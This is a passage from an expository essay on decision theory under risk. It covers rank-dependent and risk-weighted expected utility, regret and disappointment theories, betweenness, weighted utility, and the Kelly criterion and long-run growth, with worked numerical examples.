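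They then moved X from below Y to above it and measured the reduction again. The probabilities of Y and Z had not changed, and Z was still the worst outcome, but Y was now second best instead of best. In a rank-dependent theory, this can greatly change Y's weight. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, an outcome with a 30% chance has a weight of 0.32 if it is the best, but 0.16 if an outcome with a 40% chance overtakes it.

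Bernheim and Sprenger calculated that standard estimates of the theory predict falls of 22% to 46% in their experiment, but they observed changes ranging from a 3% fall to a 3% rise. When the experimenters varied the probabilities and left the ranks alone, the responses implied a clearly curved weighting function. This is evidence against explaining the small changes by supposing that subjects treated probabilities almost as expected utility theory requires, in which case rank would hardly matter.

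A possible explanation is that people ignore X because it is the same in both gambles, and compare only what differs. Bernheim and Sprenger therefore ran a version in which they raised X and lowered both Y and Z, so that no outcome was the same in both gambles. They again found no effect of rank.

Another experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger contradicted the predictions of both the 1979 theory and rank dependence. They split one outcome into two slightly different ones, each half as likely. The 1979 theory's separate weighting predicts that this should make the gamble more attractive, as with the $99 prize above, and rank dependence predicts almost no change, but people valued the gamble less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because they are harder to understand. On this view, a sure thing has special appeal partly because it needs no working out.

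In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker replies that the experiments captured well-known heuristics rather than people's genuine preferences. He also argues that others had already found violations of rank dependence, and that Bernheim and Sprenger used the wrong formula for the original theory. The first objection has limited force, because if people regularly use heuristics with three-outcome gambles, a theory that ignores them will predict their choices badly, even if it describes what they would prefer after careful thought.

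People also probably don't have a single attitude to risk that applies to all their choices. Tversky and Kahneman found that students who were more cautious about gains tended to be less cautious about losses, although the correlations were weak. If the weights partly reflect confusion or the wording of a question, we can't use them to determine how a rational person should choose. But someone who fully understands a gamble might still care more about its worst outcomes than their probabilities warrant.

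### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak argues that this can be entirely reasonable. Her theory has no reference point, and it doesn't treat overweighting as a mistake. Besides utilities and probabilities, a person has a risk function r, which takes each probability to a number between 0 and 1. It must be continuous and increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If we list the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best as x₁ to xₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

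REU = u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(chance of xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that much. She then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is her chance of getting at least the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the formula is the same as Quiggin's, but that Buchak uses it to say what people may rationally do.

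A person with the risk function r(p) = p² values a gamble at the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that a single draw does. With r(p) = p³, the value is the expected utility of the worst of three draws.

If every pound is worth the same to her, the coin toss for £100 or nothing is worth r(½) × £100, or £25. An expected utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of the number of pounds also values it at £25, and the two agree about every gamble that offers a single prize or nothing. They disagree when both outcomes pay something. If the coin pays £200 or £100, the first person values it at £125, still £25 below its average, while the second values it at about £146. Adding £100 to both outcomes reduces the effect of diminishing utility but doesn't change the amount the risk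 function takes off.

Arif Ahmed, in a review of Buchak's book, illustrates the weighting with a coin bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If r(p) = p² and every dollar has equal value, the bet is worth −1 + ¼ × 2, or −$0.50, so an agent would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Reducing the possible loss by about 67 cents, or raising the possible gain by $2, could persuade the agent to accept. An improvement to the worse outcome counts three times as much as the same improvement to the better one, although both outcomes are equally likely.

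The Allais choices now fit easily. Recall that A is $1 million for certain, and B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. C gives an 11% chance of $1 million and D a 10% chance of $5 million. Let nothing have utility 0 and $1 million have utility 1. With r(p) = p², she prefers A to B if

1 > 0.99² + 0.10² × [u($5 million) − 1],

which holds as long as $5 million has a utility below 2.99. She prefers D to C if 0.10² × u($5 million) is greater than 0.11², which requires a utility above 1.21. So this risk function needs some help from diminishing utility. With r(p) = p³, it needs none. If $5 million is worth exactly five times as much as $1 million, B has a value of 0.974, against 1 for A, and D has a value of 0.005, against 0.0013 for C.

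### Why rationality might leave this open

Buchak and her opponents agree that decision theory is about taking effective means to one's ends. The ends are outcomes. Utilities measure how much the agent wants each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely each act is to bring it about. Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities don't determine which act is the best means when one act has a better worst case and another has a better average. In her view, it is up to the agent to decide how much a guarantee is worth compared with a chance of something better.

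Expected utility theory leaves a person no choice about how much weight to give a chance of a good outcome. As Briggs explains, a 50% chance of a million dollars always contributes the same amount to a gamble's value, whatever the gamble's other outcomes are. Buchak thinks a person may also care about features of the gamble as a whole, such as how bad the worst case is and how widely the outcomes vary. A 20% chance of a million dollars can then be worth more than twice as much to her as a 10% chance, even though the prize itself is worth the same. For example, if she weights a probability p of winning by r(p) = p² and gets nothing if she loses, the 20% chance is worth four times as much.

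On Buchak's view, as Easwaran puts it, improving any possible outcome must make a gamble better, though not necessarily in proportion to that outcome's probability. This is why r must be increasing and why the theory respects stochastic dominance. The requirement also rules out maximin, the policy of judging a gamble only by its worst outcome, because improving any other outcome makes no difference under maximin. Easwaran shows that a variant of the theory can give the worst outcome infinite weight, and so priority over all others, while still counting improvements to the rest.

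Buchak also proves a theorem like Savage's. If a person's preferences satisfy her axioms, there is exactly one risk function r and one set of probabilities that represent them, along with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. Her defenders can therefore answer the charge that r is a device for explaining away awkward choices, because preferences determine r as definitely as they determine utility in the orthodox theory. But her axioms are weaker than Savage's, and whether someone should adopt them instead depends on whether she can accept the preferences they allow.

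They allow a choice that seems hard to accept. The person with r(p) = p³ picks A over B, and the two gambles pay the same on tickets 1 to 89 of the hundred. If she considered only tickets 90 to 100, A would give her $1 million and B would give her a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. She would then prefer B, valuing it at 3.76 and A at 1. So she chooses A even though B is just as good if the ticket is one of the first 89 and better if it is one of the last eleven.

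Buchak replies that such comparisons are decisive only when made one fully specific possibility at a time. On ticket 100, B pays nothing and A pays a million, so B isn't better in every case. Grouping ticket 100 with the ten winning tickets hides the risk that worries her. Ahmed thinks the reasons for accepting dominance also support the stronger principle. Suppose someone prefers one lottery ticket to another, and a coin will decide whether she gets a ticket or a fixed fee. It seems obvious that she should want the ticket at stake to be the one she prefers, but Buchak's theory doesn't require this. Critics also argue that people with such preferences can end up paying to avoid free information or accepting a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

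Ahmed's example is persuasive to someone who thinks each ticket has a fixed worth that stays the same from one gamble to the next, but Buchak denies that tickets have such a worth. The drawback of her view is that we can no longer evaluate a complicated gamble by evaluating its parts and combining the results.

### Putting risk into the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can try to keep this convenience and still allow the same choices by redescribing the outcomes, as Maurice does in his reply about his holidays. Whatever a cautious person dislikes about taking risks then counts as part of what she gets.

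The philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* that this can always be done for the preferences Buchak allows. In her formula, each outcome's utility is multiplied by a weight. We can write that weight as the outcome's probability multiplied by a factor s:

s = [r(chance of at least this) − r(chance of better)] / (chance of exactly this).

Each outcome then contributes p × s × u. Buchak groups s with the probability p and says that the person weights outcomes in an unusual way. Pettigrew groups s with the utility u and says that the outcome is worth s × u when it results from this gamble, so the person is maximizing expected utility.

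For the coin toss with r(p) = p², s is ½ for winning and 1½ for losing. If £100 for certain has utility 100, then £100 won on the toss has utility 50. Getting nothing has utility 0 either way, so the toss's average utility is 25, as before. Pettigrew's explanation is that a cautious person cares how sure she was of getting what she got. When she wins the £100, she knows she was lucky, so it is worth less to her than £100 that was never in doubt.

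However, this explanation depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale. On an equally good scale, £100 for certain has utility 0 and nothing has utility −100. Winning the toss then has utility 0 and losing it has utility −150, so risk makes losing worse but takes nothing away from winning. Her choices are the same, but the explanation of what bothers her is different. If she cares about luck in the way Pettigrew describes, it should not matter which scale we use.

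Buchak objects that expected utility theory no longer rules out any ranking of acts if every outcome is redescribed to include the act that led to it. No outcome can then result from more than one act, so whatever the ranking and the probabilities, we can choose utilities that give the acts expected utilities in the same order. We also can't learn anything from someone's choice between two gambles about how she will choose between two others, because the two pairs have no outcomes in common.

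Pettigrew answers that his version isn't empty, because the utility of an outcome within a gamble must equal s times its utility when it is certain. With this restriction, preferences that satisfy Buchak's axioms again fix a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. This is a good answer, but the restriction comes directly from Buchak's risk function, and without her theory it is hard to see why anyone's utilities should take exactly this form.

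Her other objection is that redescription confuses means with ends. Utility should measure how much a person wants the outcome, and the gamble is only a means of getting it. Pettigrew replies that people do care how outcomes come about, and that this can be reasonable. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a man must either kill one prisoner himself or let a firing squad shoot twelve, including that one. It isn't irrational for the man to think that the prisoner's death would be worse if he did the killing. Pettigrew sees no reason why an act could affect the value of a death but not the value of £50.

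The analogy is weaker than it looks, because someone who refuses to kill can point to what is bad about killing, whichever theory of choice he accepts. A person who takes £50 for certain over the coin toss may say only that she wanted to be sure of getting something. If she wins a similar toss the next day and feels no regret or unease, it is strange to insist that her £100 is worth half of what it would otherwise have been. Buchak's theory describes her more naturally. Redescription works better for someone who would lie awake before the toss or blame herself afterwards, and her choices can be explained without a special risk function.

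In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2016), Pettigrew presents the result as a defence of orthodoxy, since the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. But a defender who accepts the redescription gives up much of what the orthodox theory was supposed to do, because it now permits choosing A and D and so can't be used to criticize someone who does. The remaining disagreement is about whether that person's attitude to risk is one of her ends or part of how she pursues them.

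### Outcomes that are themselves gambles

The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise the separate objection that real outcomes are themselves gambles. Winning a million dollars doesn't settle how someone's life will go, since she may still lose the money, fall ill or meet the person she marries. If her ends are what ultimately happens to her, the risk function should apply to the whole range of lives that each choice might lead to, and this changes the results.

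Suppose that the person who values every pound equally and has r(p) = p² also faces other events that will make her richer or poorer by up to £1,000. Every amount in that range is equally likely, and the toss for £100 or nothing has no effect on these events. She now compares the worse of two draws from her total future wealth if she takes the toss with the worse of two draws if she doesn't. The toss is worth about £48.77 to her, up from £25, because the other events usually determine which draw is worse, whatever the result of the toss.

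The same thing happens to the Allais choices. Let $5 million have twice the utility of $1 million, which is within the range where r(p) = p² recommends A and D. If the rest of her life can add or subtract up to a quarter of the utility of the million, again with every amount equally likely, A has a value of about 0.917 and B about 0.923, so she now chooses B. She still chooses D. The theory was supposed to make sense of choosing A and D, but it no longer recommends that pair once it takes account of a fairly modest uncertainty about the rest of her life.

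Buchak's defenders could propose risk functions much steeper than p², but these run into the same kind of trouble that Rabin and his successors raised for diminishing utility. To value the £100 toss at £25 with the £1,000 uncertainty in the background, a person would need a risk function of about p⁶³, which means judging her future by the worst of 63 draws. She would then value a coin toss for £1 million or nothing at about £31.

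Alternatively, she could treat the prizes as final and leave the rest of her life out of the calculation. This keeps the Allais choices, but it makes her decisions depend on which outcomes she treats as final. Suppose a coin pays £100 on heads, and on tails she tosses again for £100 or nothing. If she counts only the final payouts, she has a 75% chance of £100, which is worth £56.25 with r(p) = p². If she counts the second toss as an outcome worth £25, the whole gamble is worth £43.75. An expected utility maximizer values the gamble at £75 either way, so she can use whatever level of detail is convenient, but someone who uses Buchak's rule needs a reason for choosing one level over another.

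## Regret, disappointment and betweenness

In Buchak's theory, an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks against the gamble's other outcomes. People also compare what they get with what they would have got from a different choice. Someone who turns down a bet on heads and then sees the coin land heads may wish she had taken it. If she foresees this regret, it may affect her decision.

### Regret theory

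Sugden (2015), in *The history of ‘Regret Theory’*, recalls that three very similar theories appeared in 1982, by David Bell, by Peter Fishburn, and by Graham Loomes and himself. They had worked independently. In these theories, a person compares two options state by state. Suppose one option pays x₁ to xₙ in states with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the other pays y₁ to yₙ. She prefers the first if

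p₁Q(u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)) > 0.

The function Q describes how much each difference in utility affects a person's choice. If Q is proportional to the difference, the person maximizes expected utility. Regret theory assumes that Q grows more than proportionally, because people especially regret missing out on something much better.

This can lead to circular preferences. Suppose utility equals the payoff and each difference is multiplied by its absolute value, so a gain of 2 counts as 4 and a loss of 2 counts as −4. The three states below are equally likely.

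| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A pays 1 less than B in states 1 and 2, and 2 more in state 3. Since −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, she prefers A to B. She prefers B to C, and C to A, by the same calculation. Yet all three options give an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3, so any theory in which only the probabilities of the payoffs matter must rank them equally. She would still prefer A to B if we added 0.1 to each of B's payoffs, although B would then stochastically dominate A.

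Most theorists treated this as proof of irrationality. Sugden replies that regret is a familiar feeling that doesn't seem irrational, and that someone who expects to feel it still maximizes the average of what she will experience. In state 2, for example, A's payoff of 2 is a disappointment if she turned down B and a relief if she turned down C. Maurice gave the same reply about his holidays. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden add that on their account of choices among three or more options, nobody can use such preferences to drain a person's money.

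The defence depends on her having these feelings. If she will never find out what B would have paid, she has much less to regret, and if she feels no regret, then regret gives her no reason to choose in a circle. A defender also cannot keep regret and drop the cycles, because Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, prove that if regret governs a person's choices and her preferences are transitive, she must be an expected utility maximizer.

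### Do people choose in circles?

Psychologists had already found a pattern that looks like a cycle of preferences. Offered a 97% chance of $4 or a 31% chance of $16, most people choose the $4 gamble but put a higher price on the $16 one. This may show only that people choose and set prices in different ways. In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) ran an experiment in which that difference could not produce cycles, and still found systematic cycles of the kind regret theory predicts.

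The direction of the cycles matters because careless mistakes could produce cycles in either direction. Suppose a person can choose between a long shot that pays £18 on tickets 1 to 30 of 100, a safer bet that pays £8 on tickets 1 to 60 in the same draw, and £4 for certain. If £4, £8 and £18 have utilities of 1, 1.6 and 3, and differences in utility count as before, the person prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to the £4, and the £4 to the safer bet. No increasing utility function combined with this Q gives the opposite cycle.

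Regret theory also predicts that choices between the same two gambles will change when their wins overlap differently. Han Bleichrodt, speaking at the same 2015 session as Sugden, described an experiment that Loomes published in 1988. Gamble A paid a prize on tickets 1 to 40, and gamble B paid £12 on sixty of the hundred tickets. When B won on tickets 41 to 100, A's prize had to be £17.52 for the two gambles to be equally attractive. When B won on tickets 1 to 60, A's prize had to be £22.58. The two amounts would be the same for an expected utility maximizer. According to regret theory, A is less appealing in the overlapping version because B also pays £12 on A's winning tickets, which reduces A's advantage there by that amount.

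But the layout had changed too. The overlapping version needed three columns, for tickets 1–40, 41–60 and 61–100, so B's £12 appeared twice instead of once. People may give an outcome more weight when they see it in more places, even if its total probability is the same. This event-splitting effect would make B look better even if regret played no part.

Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested for the two effects separately in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993) and concluded that event-splitting largely explained the apparent regret effects in earlier experiments. Steven Humphrey confirmed this in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995). The result is awkward for regret theory because Sugden, who helped develop the theory, also helped produce the result, using the kind of display on which much of the supporting evidence relied.

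The cycles themselves have held up better. *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998) reports four further experiments in which Starmer and Sugden found the same predominance of cycles in one direction and showed that event-splitting was not the cause. However, the cycles were more common when they laid out the options in a matrix, which makes the options easy to compare state by state.

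More recent experiments give regret theory little support. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, examined evidence for salience theory, which also predicts that people give extra weight to states where the payoffs differ sharply. After controlling for event-splitting, they found no consistent effect of how the payoffs line up. *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) reports an effect in the opposite direction, which came from a minority of subjects. Such people would choose B over A in the table above, because B pays more in two of the three states. Some people do seem to make cyclical choices, but regret is a doubtful explanation.

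### Disappointment

A person can also compare an outcome with what she expected from the gamble she chose. In an example of Bell's, a $5,000 bonus pleases a worker who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected $10,000. If people could choose their expectations, they would do best to expect the worst of every gamble and never be disappointed. In *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, Gul (1991) avoids this problem by comparing each outcome with the value of the gamble.

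Let V be the gamble's value on the utility scale. Outcomes at or below V count 1 + β times as much as they otherwise would, so

V = [sum of p × u above V + (1 + β) × sum of p × u at or below V] / [chance of above V + (1 + β) × chance of at or below V].

If β is 0, this is expected utility. If β is positive, the person is averse to disappointment. Suppose β = 1 and utility equals money. For an even chance of 100 or 0, the 0 counts double, and

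V = (0.5 × 100 + 2 × 0.5 × 0) / (0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 50/1.5 ≈ 33.3.

V appears on both sides of the formula because we can't tell which outcomes are disappointing until we know what the gamble is worth. Suppose a gamble gives equal chances of 0, 40 and 100. If we assume 40 is above V, then V = 140/4 = 35, which is consistent. If we raise the top prize to 160, the same assumption gives V = 50, which contradicts it. Counting 40 as disappointing instead gives V = 240/5 = 48, which is consistent. So raising the top prize can make the middle outcome disappointing.

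*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) connects Gul's theory with a statistical method that penalizes errors in one direction more heavily. An ordinary average is the number that minimizes the expected squared distance to the outcomes. Gul's V minimizes the same quantity, but with shortfalls penalized 1 + β times as heavily as surpluses.

Gul's theory can accommodate the Allais choices, but not easily. With β = 1, someone chooses both A and D only if $5 million is worth between about 1.11 and 1.20 times as much to her as $1 million. If $5 million is worth five times as much, β has to be above 39. The theory accommodates Rabin's small bet more easily. Someone who values every dollar equally and has β = 0.2 refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount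 above $1,200.

The trouble is that she is just as cautious about pennies. Rabin and Kőszegi (2007) observe that such theories imply substantial aversion to any risk. With β = 1, she won't risk losing one cent on a fair coin flip unless she could win more than two cents.

### Betweenness

Gul's theory replaces the independence axiom with a weaker requirement called betweenness. If a person is indifferent between two gambles, she must also be indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two. If she prefers one to the other, any mixture must rank between them. Unlike betweenness, independence also restricts her preferences when each gamble is mixed with an unrelated third one.

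Every gamble over three prizes can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner is a prize received for certain. Indifference curves join the gambles that a person finds equally good. Under independence these curves are straight and parallel. Betweenness keeps them straight but lets their slopes differ, so as her gambles improve, she can demand a different increase in the chance of the best prize for accepting the same increase in the chance of the worst. Eddie Dekel proved in 1986 that someone who satisfies betweenness, along with the usual background conditions, behaves as if she had a separate utility function for each level of value. *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences* (Akita, 2024) gives a shorter proof. A flat boundary separates the gambles that are better than a given one from those that are worse, and its slope gives the utilities at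 that level.

Rank-dependent theories usually violate betweenness. The person who values every pound equally and has r(p) = p² is indifferent between £25 for certain and the toss for £100 or nothing. Now suppose she flips another coin to decide between them. She has a 50% chance of £25, a 25% chance of £100 and a 25% chance of nothing, which is worth

0.75² × £25 + 0.25² × £75 = £18.75.

She would pay up to £6.25 to avoid breaking the tie with a coin. Doody points out in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* that this conflicts with the intuition that if it is rational to take either of two options, it is rational to let a coin decide. A defender of Buchak can answer that the coin creates a new gamble with its own spread of outcomes, which she may reasonably dislike. But however the coin lands, she will have an option she values at £25, so it is hard to see what she is paying to avoid.

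### Weighted utility

The economist Soo Hong Chew developed a simpler theory that satisfies betweenness. Besides its utility u, each outcome has a positive weight w, which depends on the outcome but not on its rank or on the gamble's value. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives the formula as

V = (sum of p × w × u) / (sum of p × w).

Suppose two gambles both have value V, so that each one's numerator is V times its denominator. Mixing the gambles mixes their numerators and denominators in the same proportion. The mixture's numerator is therefore still V times its denominator, so the mixture also has value V.

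Independence can fail because gambles with equal values may have different total weights. Let utility equal pounds, and let £0, £25 and £100 have weights of 3, 1.5 and 1. The toss for £100 or nothing is worth 100/(1 + 3), or £25, as it is for the person with Buchak's risk function. Someone with these weights is therefore indifferent between the toss and a certain £25. If we halve the chances of winning, a 50% chance of £25 is worth £8.33 and a 25% chance of £100 is worth £10, so she prefers the second gamble. Her preference shifts towards the bigger prize when neither prize is certain, as in the Allais choices.

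In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Williamson and Bottomley (2024) defend a version of this theory, weighted-linear utility, as the right account of rational caution. They think expected utility theory forbids reasonable preferences, and that Buchak's theory allows them only by violating betweenness, which they consider a compelling requirement. They also object that both theories make risk matter in the same way whether the stakes are loose change or millions. In Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², a coin toss for any prize is worth a quarter of the prize's utility. In the weighted theory, if £1 has a weight of 2.9 in the example above, a toss for £1 or nothing is worth about 49p, while the toss for £100 is still worth £25.

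This is a sensible pattern for a cautious person, but it means the theory can't do everything its rivals do. If her weights change smoothly with the amount, she is close to neutral about very small bets, so the theory does little to explain why some people refuse to risk $100 for $110 at every level of wealth. The weights also can't fall too quickly, because improving a good outcome could then make the gamble worse.

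Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares charities using a rank-dependent rule and a weighted rule, both applied to the difference that a donation makes, and shows how the two can give different results. Campaigns to free hens from cages did well under almost every setting, and came out worse than doing nothing only under the weighted rule at the highest level of caution tested. The campaigns did good in most of the simulations, but the weighted rule gave large harms so much weight that a small chance of great harm outweighed that good.

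A person's choices also don't determine her weights as fully as this interpretation needs. Lin shows that the utilities and weights are unique only if we fix the weights of the best and worst outcomes, for instance by setting both to 1. In the example above, we can do this by giving £0, £25 and £100 utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 and weights of 1, 0.75 and 1. These numbers imply the same choices among gambles over these prizes, but the worst outcome no longer gets more weight than the best, and £25 is now worth half as much as £100 instead of a quarter. Williamson and Bottomley therefore need a way to find out how much the prizes are worth to her, independent of her choices among gambles, before they can say that she gives bad outcomes extra weight.

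### Testing betweenness

Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho found in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) that people often violate betweenness, and that circular preferences don't explain the violations. They also used data from nine studies to fit Gul's theory and two theories that weight probabilities. Each theory has one more parameter than expected utility, and all three fitted much better.

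Gambles with only two outcomes are a poor test for distinguishing probability weighting from betweenness. *Prospect theory in betweenness form for binary lotteries* reanalyses an influential experiment usually cited as evidence for probability weighting, and finds that a theory satisfying betweenness fits the data even better than prospect theory.

Camerer and Ho found that violations of betweenness were less systematic when they described a mixture as a gamble whose prizes were other gambles, instead of listing the final probabilities. The tie-breaking argument concerns choices described in that way, where a coin decides between two options that a person finds equally good. Camerer and Ho's experiments are therefore better evidence against betweenness as a description of how people respond to lists of probabilities than against the intuition that supports it as a rule.

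## Maximizing long-run growth

The theories so far explain caution by the chooser's attitudes, such as how much she values money or how she feels about risk. The way bets combine can also give a bettor reason to be cautious. If she reinvests her winnings, each bet multiplies what the earlier bets left her, and a strategy with a very high average payoff can ruin almost everyone who follows it. Some mathematicians, gamblers and physicists conclude that she should choose the strategy that makes her wealth grow fastest in the long run.

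### The Kelly fraction

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler with a private wire that gives him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even odds. If the wire never made a mistake, he would stake all his money on every game. Kelly asks how much the gambler should stake if the wire is sometimes wrong.

Suppose it is right 60% of the time, and the gambler stakes a fraction f of his money on each game. A win multiplies his money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If he starts with V₀, then W wins and L losses leave him with

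V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Over a long series he wins close to 60% of his bets, so the logarithm of his money grows per bet by about

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest at f = 0.2, where its slope, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero. He should therefore stake 20% of his money on every game, and it will grow by about 2% a game. For any even-money bet, the Kelly fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If a bet with a chance p of winning pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the fraction is p − (1 − p)/b.

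The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 games. The typical result is what the gambler has after exactly 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Share staked | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | about $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | about $8.3 billion | $0 |

Staking everything gives the highest average, but that average comes entirely from a chance of less than one in 10²² of winning all 100 games. If the gambler keeps staking everything forever, he goes broke with probability 1.

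Kelly argues that his rule has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He uses the logarithm of wealth because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. This reasoning fails if, in Kelly's example, the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His winnings then don't compound, and he should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest average return. Kelly also accepts that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with being rich.

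The mathematician Edward Thorp used the rule to size his bets when counting cards at blackjack, and Thorp (2006) extends it to the stock market. In practice the bettor has to estimate his chance of winning, and if he overestimates it, he bets too much. If the wire is right only 55% of the time, a gambler who still stakes 20% of his money has a growth rate of almost zero, even though he is more likely to win than lose each bet. Many followers of Kelly therefore stake only a half or a third of the amount the formula gives. If the wire is right 60% of the time, staking half that amount still gives about three quarters of the maximum growth rate.

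### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who always stake a fixed fraction of their money. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman extended the comparison to strategies that change the stake from bet to bet, including in response to earlier outcomes. His *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* contains two main results about the long run.

The Kelly strategy maximizes the expected growth of the logarithm of wealth at each bet. If a rival strategy's shortfalls from this maximum add up without limit, then with probability 1 the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's also grows without limit. No strategy can outgrow Kelly's in this way.

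The other result is that a Kelly bettor reaches a wealth target in fewer bets on average than someone using any essentially different strategy, provided the target is high enough. Breiman's proof leaves out bets with certain special combinations of odds and probabilities.

Neither result implies that the Kelly strategy is best for a particular number of bets. Someone who has $100 and needs $200 after a single toss has to stake everything. Breiman also describes strategies, different from Kelly's, that give the best chance of reaching a target within a fixed number of tosses.

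Finkelstein and Whitley show in *Optimal strategies for repeated games* (1981) that, after any number of bets, the average ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1. But the rival can still have more wealth on average. After one bet on the 60% wire, a gambler who staked everything has either 2/1.2 times as much as the Kelly bettor or nothing, so the average ratio is 0.6 × 2/1.2 = 1. Yet his average wealth has grown by 20%, compared with only 4% for the Kelly bettor.

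### Betting the Earth

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended the opposite view in a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler). He agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Bentham, and said he felt very strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

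Bankman-Fried first wanted to be sure the two Earths would not interact, since people from one might have settled the other anyway. He was willing to play when he took the example as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen asked whether repeated play would end in nonexistence, he answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the average number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds there is a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths and otherwise nothing, so the average is about 1.22. After a hundred rounds the average is above 7, but the chance that anything is left is about 6 in 10³⁰. A Kelly bettor would stake 2% of her wealth on a bet with these odds, but she would refuse Cowen's game because it requires her to stake everything.

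Someone who values the second Earth as much as the first can accept all these figures and still play. For her, a hundred rounds are better than ten. But the average result can't justify a policy of always playing another round, because a player who never stops loses everything with probability 1. She has to stop at some point, and whenever she does, one more round would have had a higher average.

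FTX collapsed later in 2022. *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) reports that Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding its customers. His fraud is little evidence for or against the argument, since people can be honest or dishonest whatever their attitude to risk.

### Almost surely ahead

Breiman's theorem doesn't prove Bankman-Fried's answer wrong, though the answer may be wrong. The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1971 that a strategy can be almost certain to end up ahead of another and still have lower expected utility, however many bets there are. This is because expected utility also depends on how far ahead or behind the strategy ends up. For someone who values every dollar equally, staking everything on the 60% wire has a higher expected utility than the Kelly strategy after any fixed number of games, and the difference grows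 with each game.

The same objection applies to someone more cautious than Kelly. Consider a person with a relative risk aversion of 2, twice that of someone with logarithmic utility. Her utility is −1/w when her wealth is w. If she starts with $1 and stakes 20% on the wire, she will have $1.20 or $0.80. The average of 1/w is then

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1,

which is what it would be if she kept her dollar. She is therefore indifferent between the Kelly strategy and not betting at all, and since every further bet has the same effect, this holds for ten bets or ten million. Her own best stake is about 10%. If she can use it for 100 bets, she values the opportunity as highly as a sure increase from $100 to $276.

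Real bettors have to stop, often quite soon, and after 100 games the Kelly gambler still has about an 18% chance of having less money than he started with. It is hard to see why someone who minds this more than he does must be making a mistake, though a growth maximizer may find it perverse to be indifferent to ten million bets that are practically certain to make her extremely rich.

If her utility happens to be logarithmic, the disagreement disappears, because the Kelly strategy then maximizes her expected utility after any number of bets.

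### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters thinks that growth comes first and that economists have misunderstood what utility functions are for. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters 2019) illustrates this with a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. Suppose she starts with $100 and must bet all her wealth on each toss. Her average wealth after one toss is $105. After two tosses she has $225 with probability 1/4, $90 with probability 1/2 and $36 with probability 1/4. Her average wealth has risen to $110.25, but the probability that she has lost money is 3/4.

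One head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so her typical wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses her average wealth is about $13,150, but with 50 heads and 50 tails she has 52 cents. She has about a 14% chance of ending with more than she started with.

Peters explains the difference with ergodicity, a concept from physics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time, along a single history, equals its average over all the possible outcomes at one moment. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic. The average of $13,150 is roughly what each player would get if a huge group pooled their winnings, which a single player cannot do.

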